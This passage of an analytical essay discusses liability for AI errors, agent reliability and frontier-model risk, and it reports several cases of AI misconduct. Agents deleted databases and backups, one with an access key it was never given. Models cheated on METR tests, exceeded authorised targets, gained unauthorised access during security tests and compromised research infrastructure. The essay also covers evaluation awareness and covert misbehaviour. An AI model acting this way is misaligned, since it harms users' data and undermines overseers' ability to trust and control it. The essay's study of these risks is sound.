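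Goldman also worries that OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the industry standard by which courts judge it. Learned Hand dealt with a similar problem in 1932, in a case about tugs that had no working radios to receive the weather forecast and lost their barges in a storm. Few other tug owners supplied radios either, but Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

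### A chatbot's promise in Hangzhou

In June 2025, a Chinese man named Liang asked a chatbot about a university for his sibling's application. The chatbot gave him false information about one of the university's campuses. When he objected, it insisted that it was right and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After he showed it the university's official admissions information, it admitted the mistake and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. He did, asking for 9,999 yuan (City News Service, *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000. Court says it doesn't have to pay*).

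The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. According to *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), in the Chinese legal newspaper 浙江法治报, the court reasoned that the promise did not bind the company because an AI system isn't a legal person, the company had not used it to convey any such promise, and Liang could not reasonably rely on one.

The court then chose fault-based liability over strict liability because a chatbot has no specific use and no workable quality standard, its answers are not usually very dangerous, and the provider cannot adequately foresee or control them. The judges also feared that strict liability would hold back the AI industry.

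The court judged the provider against three duties. A provider must strictly screen out illegal content, warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, with a specific warning when an important interest is at stake, and use the industry's usual methods to improve accuracy. The court found no fault because this provider had put notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and next to the chat, and its system looked up documents before answering. Liang had no evidence that he had lost an opportunity or money, and the court found that the false information had not materially affected his decision about where to apply.

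This result seems fair for Liang's complaint, but two of the reasons for rejecting strict liability are weaker than they look. A provider can't foresee each false answer, but it can measure its error rate and control how often the system abstains. And a chatbot has no specific use because its provider chose to sell it for general use. A company that tests its product for one medical use shouldn't face a stricter rule than a company whose chatbot answers the same questions without being tested for any medical use.

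The court partly answered this objection by requiring more of services in sensitive fields such as health care and counselling, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), a commentary by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons. The commentary leaves open what a provider would owe a child or a mentally vulnerable person who suffered real harm.

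Air Canada had to honour what its chatbot had said about refunds. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts that the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". A German medical practice also failed with the argument that its chatbot was a third party, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). The Air Canada decision is compatible with the one in Liang's case because the airline's chatbot was describing its own fares on its own website, so a customer had good reason to believe it, while Liang had a much less plausible promise from a general chatbot.

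### The EU's revised product liability rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, imposes strict liability for certain kinds of harm. It covers products marketed from 9 December 2026, including software such as AI systems that people use online. If a provider substantially modifies an older model after that date, the modified model counts as a new product.

An injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. A provider can't make a defective product safe by adding a warning, or use a contract to exclude liability to the injured person. OpenAI and the Hangzhou provider would therefore get much less help from their warnings under these rules. If a provider withholds relevant evidence that it has to disclose, the court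 must presume a defect unless the provider proves otherwise. This helps claimants like Walters, who know little about how the provider works.

A provider can escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time. Showing that the provider itself did not know about the defect is not enough. The defence covers only undiscoverable defects, and every provider knows about hallucination, even though none can fully remove it. A provider might still use the defence for a specific weakness, such as a mistake triggered by a very rare combination of drugs.

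But a false answer doesn't automatically make a system defective. A provider can reply that the public isn't entitled to expect perfection, and a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. The court must then decide what error rate people may expect, and the directive doesn't specify one.

The preamble to the European Union's directive also excludes "information", such as the content of an e-book, so a reader harmed by following a wrong dose in one has no claim under these rules. A chatbot provider could argue that its answers are information too, and courts will have to decide whether they are. The answers are probably better treated as part of how the software behaves, because a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm.

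The directive covers only some losses:

| What happens | Can the person claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A patient bleeds after wrong advice about two drugs | Yes, if the system is defective and courts don't treat the answer as mere information |
| A saver loses money after wrong advice about a pension | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime | No, not for damage to reputation |
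| A defective system destroys someone's only copies of family photographs | Yes |
| A defective system destroys a company's files | No |

Neither Walters nor Liang could have used it. People with financial or reputational losses have to rely on national law, which sometimes helps them more. The Munich court, for example, granted an injunction against Google without requiring fault. The European Commission proposed a directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but the EU formally withdrew it in early 2025, according to IAPP's *AI as product vs. AI as service*.

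### Putting a price on the remaining errors

In the drug interaction example, a provider that took every precaution the Hand formula requires would still leave about €0.20 of expected harm per question. Injured users bear that cost under negligence, while under strict liability the provider pays and has to recover the money from its customers.

American law requires people who blast with dynamite or keep a tiger to compensate anyone they injure, even if they took reasonable precautions. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues for treating the development of the most advanced AI similarly. *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview with him on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, presents the main advantage of this approach, that a company's liability grows with the danger it creates. A provider would pay almost nothing for errors about films and a lot for errors about drug doses. It would also have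 a reason to look for precautions that no court or regulator has thought of.

Liability for AI errors that no one could prevent is disputed in the United States. According to Stanciuc's *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026), the White House wants to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes the main disagreement as whether companies should pay for all harm their AI agents cause or only for harm that reasonable precautions would have prevented. Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, defends the second approach, negligence, with qualifications, because it is general and flexible.

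In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders (2026) accept that liability could make many current uses of AI agents unprofitable, including AI lawyers and doctors, and write, "We're OK with this outcome." They argue that a company is liable for what its human staff write and sign, so excusing it when software does the same work would reward it for replacing people. They also ask why anyone would let an AI agent shop for them if the company behind it won't take responsibility for unwanted purchases.

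The comparison with human staff supports a milder rule than strict liability. A doctor commits malpractice only by falling below professional standards, and patients bear the harm from mistakes that a careful doctor would also make. The equivalent rule for AI would make the provider pay whenever a careful professional would not have given the answer, however hard the error was to prevent in software. No competent pharmacist would tell a man on warfarin to take ibuprofen without asking his doctor, so the provider would be liable for that answer, but not for every wrong one.

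Schneier and Sanders also overstate how many errors Google would have to answer for. They calculate 16,000 wrong summaries a second from an error rate of about 10% and 5 trillion searches a year, assuming that every search produces a summary. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found summaries for only 13.7% of trending searches. That rate would reduce the figure to about 2,200 a second, and most of those errors would harm nobody.

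The strongest objection to their conclusion is that a provider may withdraw a service that does more good than harm. In the example, an answer about drug interactions is worth €5 to the user. If the provider earns €0.05 from it and expects to pay €0.20 in compensation, it will stop answering. It could charge more, but people who can't afford a pharmacist might then be unable to afford the chatbot. Conversely, if only one in ten victims notices the error and sues, the provider pays an average of €0.02 per question and has little reason to improve.

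ARI's *AI Liability Report* (2025) considers alternatives, including no-fault compensation and immunity for companies that submit to audits. Some EU countries already compensate people harmed by a medicine even if it was not defective. With a similar fund for medical chatbots, patients would not have to prove a defect. Providers should pay into it according to their record of injuries, because a flat fee would charge careful providers as much as careless ones.

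## Agents whose errors are actions

A chatbot's false answer usually does no harm unless someone acts on it. An agent carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a payment card, so it acts on its own errors. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in 2026 a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 treated a developer's live database as a test copy and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data.

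Abstaining can also leave the user worse off when the system is an agent. If it stops halfway through booking a trip, she may have a flight to Lisbon and no hotel, whereas a chatbot that declines a question leaves her where she was.

### A hundred steps

An agent that gets each step right with probability *q* completes a task of *n* independent steps with probability *q*^*n*, if a single mistake ruins the task.

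| Success per step | Errors | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.949% | 1 in 1,950 | 99.5% | 95% | 60% |

An error rate of 1% per step, which would be good for a chatbot, makes an agent fail at nearly two-thirds of 100-step tasks. To succeed at 95% of them, the agent needs a per-step success rate of *q* = 0.95^(1/100), which allows about one error in 1,950 steps.

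An agent that can correct its own errors completes more long tasks than its per-step error rate alone implies. A coding agent, for example, can run its program, see it crash and fix the fault. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, an agent that repairs none of its errors completes 37% of 100-step tasks, one that repairs 90% of them completes 90%, and one that repairs 95% completes 95%.

But an agent can't repair every mistake. It can rewrite a file, but it can't unsend an email. If 5 of the 100 steps are irreversible, an agent with a 1% error rate per step has a 4.9% chance of making at least one mistake it can't repair. With 20 such steps, the chance is 18%.

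Errors also cluster, because some tasks are much harder than others. Suppose the error rate is 0.1% per step on four-fifths of the tasks and 4.6% on the rest. The average is still 1%, but the agent completes about 73% of 100-step tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

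*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two minutes. That wouldn't happen if agents made errors at a constant rate per minute of human work. Errors cluster in particular tasks, which is useful to an operator who can tell in advance which tasks will fail, but it also means that retrying a failed task often won't help.

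### How long a task an agent can finish

METR expresses an agent's ability as a time horizon, the length of task at which the agent is expected to succeed with a given probability. Task length is the time a human expert would need to complete the task, not how long the agent runs. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity.

| Model | Task length at 50% success | 95% confidence interval |
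|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs discarded | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The first row comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the second from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the rest from METR (2026). METR considers none of the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. It regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable because its tasks are too short to test the best models. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) also calculates that a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

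Few people would let an agent act alone if it failed half the time. If errors arrived at a constant rate, an agent that completed half of all 12-hour tasks would complete 80% of those lasting just under four hours and 99% of those lasting about ten minutes. METR publishes time horizons at 80% success but not at 99%, because it would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

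Real work seems to be much harder than these tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated from benchmark scores that the best models of September 2026 should have an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. He compared this with horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes, implied by figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of agents. When he compared benchmark and workplace horizons for the same models, the gap shrank to a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Naam is a commentator arguing for a position, and he discusses the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. But METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work.

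Averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, working without human help, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research institute Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for employees.

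### The same request five times

An agent that always fails at the same tenth of its tasks is easier to manage than one that fails at a different tenth each day. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks, running each task five times. Their consistency score for each task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five runs or in none scores 1, while one that succeeds in three scores 0.04.

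Consistency was low for all the models, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Over two years of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much faster. The models coped well when the researchers made their tools fail, but many did worse when someone rephrased the request. Newer models gave more realistic estimates of their own success, but on the general tasks they were not noticeably better at telling which tasks they had failed, which users need to know to decide what to check. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so current ones may do better.

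On the airline tasks, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, and serious violations were rare. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%.

### Teams that check less

A company might try to catch an agent's errors by adding more agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Catching that many would have cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between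 the two goals.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' software. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent or from that team's results on another task.

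The teams were less likely to test the finished software, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix it once they knew. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap, but less of the gap on the news task. Each programmer kept to its own part, which is sensible for one agent but left nobody responsible for the patients. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety document and to make one agent responsible for the whole system, with permission to change any part of it. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models.

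### A database and a television season

In April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus, deleted the production database of a startup called PocketOS. The deletion took nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026). The agent found an access key in the code during a routine task and used it to reach the database, according to *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026). It also deleted the backups.

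In October an agent reportedly wiped the finished edit of a season of the Swedish show *The Challenge*. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* says the agent had access to the production server. The broadcaster postponed the premiere, and the production lost "hundreds of days" of work, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*. An agent with permission to delete files can do this through an ordinary mistake, so "rogue" may be the wrong word.

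Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera is a security company that sells protection against such losses. The count can't be converted into a rate because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without damage.

### Mistakes and cheating

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in a test, or using a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. NIST, the American standards agency, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent relies on information that would not be available in the real situation.

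Models from the same company can differ widely in how often they break the rules of a task. OpenAI tested whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. OpenAI designed the test after an earlier incident, so a customer should also want results from tests the developer did not choose.

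Suppose a traveller asks an agent for a flight under €300 and the cheapest one costs €340. The agent might misread the price and buy the ticket, which would be an honest mistake. Or it might enter a false age to get a youth fare. The purchase would then appear to satisfy the request, and the traveller would discover the problem at the airport.

A single error rate can make an agent that cheats look better than one that makes only honest mistakes. Suppose two agents each handle 1,000 bookings and get 50 wrong. The first makes 50 honest mistakes, and an automatic check catches them all. The second makes 20 honest mistakes, which the check also catches, and cheats 30 times in ways that pass the check. The measured error rates are 5% for the first agent and 2% for the second, although both got 5% of bookings wrong. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which range from 11 hours to more than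 270, show how much cheating can affect a measurement.

Clearer information, better models and a second look at the result make honest mistakes rarer, and retrying can help if the mistake was partly due to chance. None of these measures reliably prevents cheating, and training an agent harder against a weak check may reward it for getting past that check. Developers need to stop rewarding cheating in training, and operators need to block the shortcut, keep the checks out of the agent's reach and inspect its actions as well as the result. METR notes that the wording of a task also affects how often models cheat, so it's worth stating what is off limits.

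Some incidents fit neither category neatly. The PocketOS agent may have misunderstood which data it was deleting, but it also used a key that nobody had given it for the task. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention, and 25 of those cases involved both overreach and deception.

### Rules based on what can be undone

An operator often can't tell in advance whether an agent will make a mistake or cheat, but can usually tell which actions would be hard to reverse. An agent should be free to take actions that someone can easily undo, and should ask before taking any others. The cost-loss rule determines where to draw the line. Suppose an agent gets 1% of purchases wrong, and travellers notice 70% of the errors when it asks them to confirm. For a non-refundable €400 ticket, asking saves €2.80 on average. If confirming takes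 30 seconds, worth €0.25, the agent should ask. For a hotel booking that takes €5 worth of trouble to correct, asking saves only about €0.04, so the agent should book without asking.

An agent should not decide which of its actions are reversible. The agent running on Opus 5 destroyed the database because it treated the data as a test copy, so it would probably have classed the deletion as harmless. Instructions are not enough either. Rabanser and colleagues cite an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. The payment system or the database should block the action until it receives approval directly from a person.

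Caps limit the damage when all other safeguards fail. An agent using a payment card with a €900 limit can't spend €9,000, whether it misreads a price or cheats. Limits on access protect data in the same way. An agent that can reach only a test database can't delete the real one, and backups should be stored where the agent's keys don't work. Caps also matter for reversible actions, since 200 refundable hotel bookings could use up a traveller's credit.

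A log should record each action, who authorised it and what was there before, so that someone can restore it. The agent must not be able to edit the log. The user also needs a way to stop the agent mid-task, but nobody can react in time to a deletion that takes nine seconds. Software can give the user time to intervene by keeping deleted files for 30 days or holding an email for ten minutes before sending it.

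Finally, the operator should suspend use automatically when failures reach a set limit. Suppose an agent buys 10,000 tickets a day and an average of 30 are still wrong after confirmation. If errors are independent, a daily limit of 50 would cause a false alarm about once in five years. If a faulty update doubled the errors, there would be about a 90% chance of reaching the limit on the first day. This works only if the operator learns of errors quickly, so it should use software to compare every ticket with the request instead of waiting for complaints. The limit should be lower for cheating, because every copy of the agent may have learned to cheat in the same way. One confirmed case of an agent giving a false age could be enough to suspend discounted fares.

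Companies sometimes suspend their own systems. In July 2026 OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI later resumed some of the work.

### Booking a trip

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Compare flights and hotels | Nothing to undo | Act freely |
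| Reserve a refundable hotel | Yes, until a deadline | Act freely under a price cap, and tell the traveller the deadline |
| Buy a ticket without a refund | No | Show names, dates, airports and total price, then ask |
| Cancel an existing ticket | Often not | Show what the traveller would lose, then ask |
| Send a passport number | No | Ask, and send it only to the airline |
| Email the traveller's host | No | Show the text, then ask |

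Suppose an agent books a trip in 60 steps, three of them irreversible: buying a ticket, sending passport details and emailing the host. At an error rate of 1% per step, 45% of trips would include at least one mistake, but only 3% would include an irreversible one. If travellers caught 70% of the irreversible errors when asked to confirm these steps, that 3% would fall to 0.9%. Ordinary software should also add up the total price, since wrong amounts were the most common violation in the airline tests.

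### When the agent asks too often

An agent that asked for permission at every step, at 30 seconds a question, would take up half an hour of the traveller's time, and she could have booked the trip herself. She would probably also stop reading the questions, as reviewers do when nearly everything they see is correct. These are good reasons not to confirm every step, but confirming only the three irreversible ones would take a minute and a half.

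The traveller can reduce this further by giving permission in advance, for instance to buy any direct flight on Friday morning for less than €350. That also lets the agent buy a cheap seat before it sells out. Another option is to make more actions reversible. In the United States, travellers who book at least a week ahead can generally cancel within 24 hours or hold the fare, so an agent could book the flight and ask her to check it that evening. Paying €15 extra for a refundable ticket would usually not be worth it, since a 1% risk of losing €400 costs only €4 on average.

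Help Net Security reports that, among successful tasks that OpenAI expected to take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. An agent that needs one correction in such a task can still save most of a working day.

The objection is strongest when almost every action in the work is irreversible. An airline that lets an agent pay 10,000 refunds a day would need about ten employees to confirm them all at 30 seconds each. It could instead let the agent pay small refunds, send large ones to staff and check a random sample of the rest. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy, because an agent that fails unpredictably at 10% of its tasks may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement for one. If many of the sampled refunds were wrong, the airline should lower the cap or take the agent off refunds,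 even if it lost most of the savings.

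## Residual risk in the most capable models

The main worry about the most capable models is tail risks, which are very unlikely but very harmful. For example, a model might help someone make a biological weapon, or escape its developer's control. An airline can limit its losses from a refund agent by lowering the cap on refunds, but no cap limits the harm in these cases.

The usual argument for releasing such a model is that every useful technology carries residual risk. On this view, a developer that has reduced the model's risk and weighed the rest against the benefits may release it, just as a drug company may sell a medicine that harms a few patients. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), similarly writes that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero" but that the right choices can make them very small.

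The argument works for medicines because they mostly meet five conditions:

1. Testing can show how often the product fails.
2. The worst loss has a limit.
3. Failures appear early and one at a time.
4. The company can withdraw the product.
5. The people at risk share the benefits or have agreed to the risk.

It is much less clear that the most capable models meet them.

### A billion flights without a failure

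In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made the classic argument that trials cannot establish very low failure rates, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example is a flight control program allowed to fail on only one in a billion ten-hour flights, or about once in 10 billion hours. A tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. A target of one failure per billion hours would shorten these waits only tenfold. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a program meets the stricter target requires 30 billion hours without a failure.

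Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli analysed a program that failed on 98% of inputs after engineers removed one bug, and on less than 0.1% after they removed six. If the improvement continued at that pace, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Adding backup programs doesn't eliminate residual risk. Suppose three separately written programs each fail once in a million runs, and the system follows the majority. If the failures are independent, at least two programs fail together in about three runs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than they would have if the failures were independent. A developer that uses one AI model to monitor another relies on a similar assumption,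 but different models tend to fail on the same questions.

The waiting time is less of an obstacle for AI companies, which can run a million copies of a model and accumulate 10 billion hours in little more than a year. Recognising a failure is harder. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts, and a fourth incident, from January, was discovered only in August. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found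 no other incident as severe.

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of about 1 in 120 million. In the 141,000 transcripts where the model could probably have reached the internet, there were three incidents, or 1 in 47,000. The higher rate is a better guide to how often incidents occur when a model has the opportunity, but neither rate predicts how a released model will behave.

Aircraft makers put software in charge of flight controls, although nobody could measure its failure rate precisely. Regulators accept it largely because engineers follow strict rules for specifying, writing and checking each part. Nobody writes a language model line by line, so its developer can offer much less evidence of this kind.

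### A model that suspects a test

These calculations hold only if a system behaves in trials as it does in use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in December 2026, reported that a pre-release Claude model had considered in 96% of cases that it might be under evaluation. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, trials will underestimate its error rate in use, however many are run. Suspecting a test could also make a model behave worse, since it may attack targets more freely if it believes they are simulated.

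Developers don't yet know how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2. A grader with access to the model's internal state judged that awareness of the test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

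A developer can instead argue that a model lacks the skill to cause a catastrophe, whatever it might try. That argument is strong while models fail the relevant tests, but they are passing more of them. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, though it thought the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR's November judgement of Mythos 5.2 was also qualitative. METR was "uncertain" but thought full automation of AI research "unlikely". METR drafted that summary, which Anthropic could then review and edit.

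### A loss too large to average

Suppose a model's release brings benefits worth €10 billion and carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an engineered epidemic that kills 10 million people. The expected loss is 1,000 deaths, or €2 billion at €2 million per death, so the release passes a simple cost-benefit analysis. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would be €20 billion and the release would fail. The decision depends on which probability is right, and no existing test can determine that.

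Many people would reject the release even at 1 in 10,000, because a society can absorb 1,000 scattered deaths but might not recover from 10 million at once. British regulators are already stricter about accidents that kill many people together. No company could pay compensation for 10 million deaths. If the worst case is human extinction, the loss also includes everyone who would have lived later, and there is no agreed figure for that in the formula.

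Amodei objects to treating AI as a gamble with fixed odds of disaster, because the odds depend on how carefully developers train, inspect and safeguard their models. He is right that developers can change the odds, but one that has reduced a risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 still can't show that it has done so.

### Late discoveries and copied weights

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's review of the company's second such report, mentions an eleven-month gap in the classifiers meant to guard against chemical and biological misuse, which Anthropic did not notice at the time. Nothing in the review suggests that anyone exploited the gap, but a developer could easily have cited the lack of known misuse during those months as evidence that its safeguards worked.

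Failures also share causes. The same outside partner built all four tests in which Claude reached real systems. An attacker who finds a way past a model's safeguards can use it on every copy of the model.

Harm can begin before release. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes agents that acted against real people during one of the UK institute's own security tests. The institute paused its riskiest tests, then tightened internet access and began monitoring runs in real time before resuming most of its work. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), Anthropic does not plan to release an internal model, "Model 2", that appears to be more powerful than Mythos. A norm that applies only on the day of release would not cover the staff and systems that work with Model 2.

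A company can partly reverse a release by switching off a model that runs on its own servers. It can't withdraw a model once other people have its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), whether it published them or someone stole them. A drug recall works because most of the pills haven't been taken yet, but a company can't take back what users have already learned from a model.

### People who never agreed

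An epidemic engineered with a model's help could kill people who have never used AI. Such people would share some of AI's benefits, such as new cancer drugs, but they have not agreed to the risk. Billions of people cannot each give consent, and the nearest substitute is for a government that answers to them to decide whether to accept the risk. At present, developers mostly make that decision themselves.

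### "Low" and "very low"

In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic raised its rating to "low" in August 2026. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to increased uncertainty after the security-test incidents.

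The August assessment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), covers what it calls misalignment, roughly the case where a model pursues something its developer would find unacceptable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed its argument at length. As Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains, it divides the risk into three parts:

- problems the company already knows about;
- unknown problems that affect a model's behaviour broadly;
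- unknown problems that appear only in particular situations.

The risk from each problem is the chance that it exists, times the harm it would do, times the share of that harm that safeguards would not stop.

The structure resembles the risk analysis for a medical device, but the entries are words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely". Two readers could agree that the risk is "low" while their estimates differ by a factor of 100. If one takes "unlikely" to mean 10% and the other 1%, multiplying two such factors gives 1 in 100 for the first reader and 1 in 10,000 for the second.

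The assessment also depends heavily on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to misbehave undetected. If that claim is wrong, a clean record is poor evidence of safety. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations. Mowshowitz doubts that the company would notice such misbehaviour, since it overlooked the unintended internet access until an incident at OpenAI prompted a review. He still agrees that the rating should be "low", mainly because so much is uncertain.

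METR, an outside reviewer, examined the part of the company's February 2026 report that rated the risk from automated research as "very low". It found that the report did not adequately support that rating.

An invented probability of 0.01% is no more reliable than a rating of "low", but developers could give probabilities for events that happen often enough to check. Anthropic could state the chance that it will discover another case of unauthorised access within six months, or that an outside tester will get past a safeguard within a week. After a few dozen such forecasts, anyone could calculate Anthropic's Brier score, a measure of accuracy that is also used for rain forecasts. A good score would be some reason to trust its judgement about rarer events.

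### Capability levels and risk thresholds

Most developers set thresholds for what a model can do instead of estimating the chance of disaster. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model passes the lower threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the higher threshold if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. The company placed Mythos 5.1 between the two, "with some uncertainty".

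The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also has two levels. A model is "High" if it could widen existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open new ones. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical ones need them during development as well. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets no maximum probability and requires only that safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk.

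The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Providers that sign it must decide in advance which "systemic" risks they would accept, using measurable tiers and a safety margin whose figures they set themselves. They must not go ahead with a model whose risk is unacceptable.

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argued for limiting risk more directly. A risk threshold could state, for example, that a model must not raise the chance of criminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. This would show how much risk the company is willing to accept, which a capability threshold does not. But they considered estimates of such risks too unreliable to base release decisions on. They recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability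 thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They also thought regulators were the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable. Developers have since followed the advice on capability thresholds much more closely than the advice on risk thresholds.

| Approach | Number | Only a word or description |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation example | One failure in a billion ten-hour flights | None |
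| Anthropic's risk report | None for the overall risk | "Low" |
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | Size of a severe harm | How likely it may be |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | None for acceptable risk | Criteria that each provider writes |
| Koessler and colleagues' proposal | Both harm and probability | None, but estimates are unreliable |

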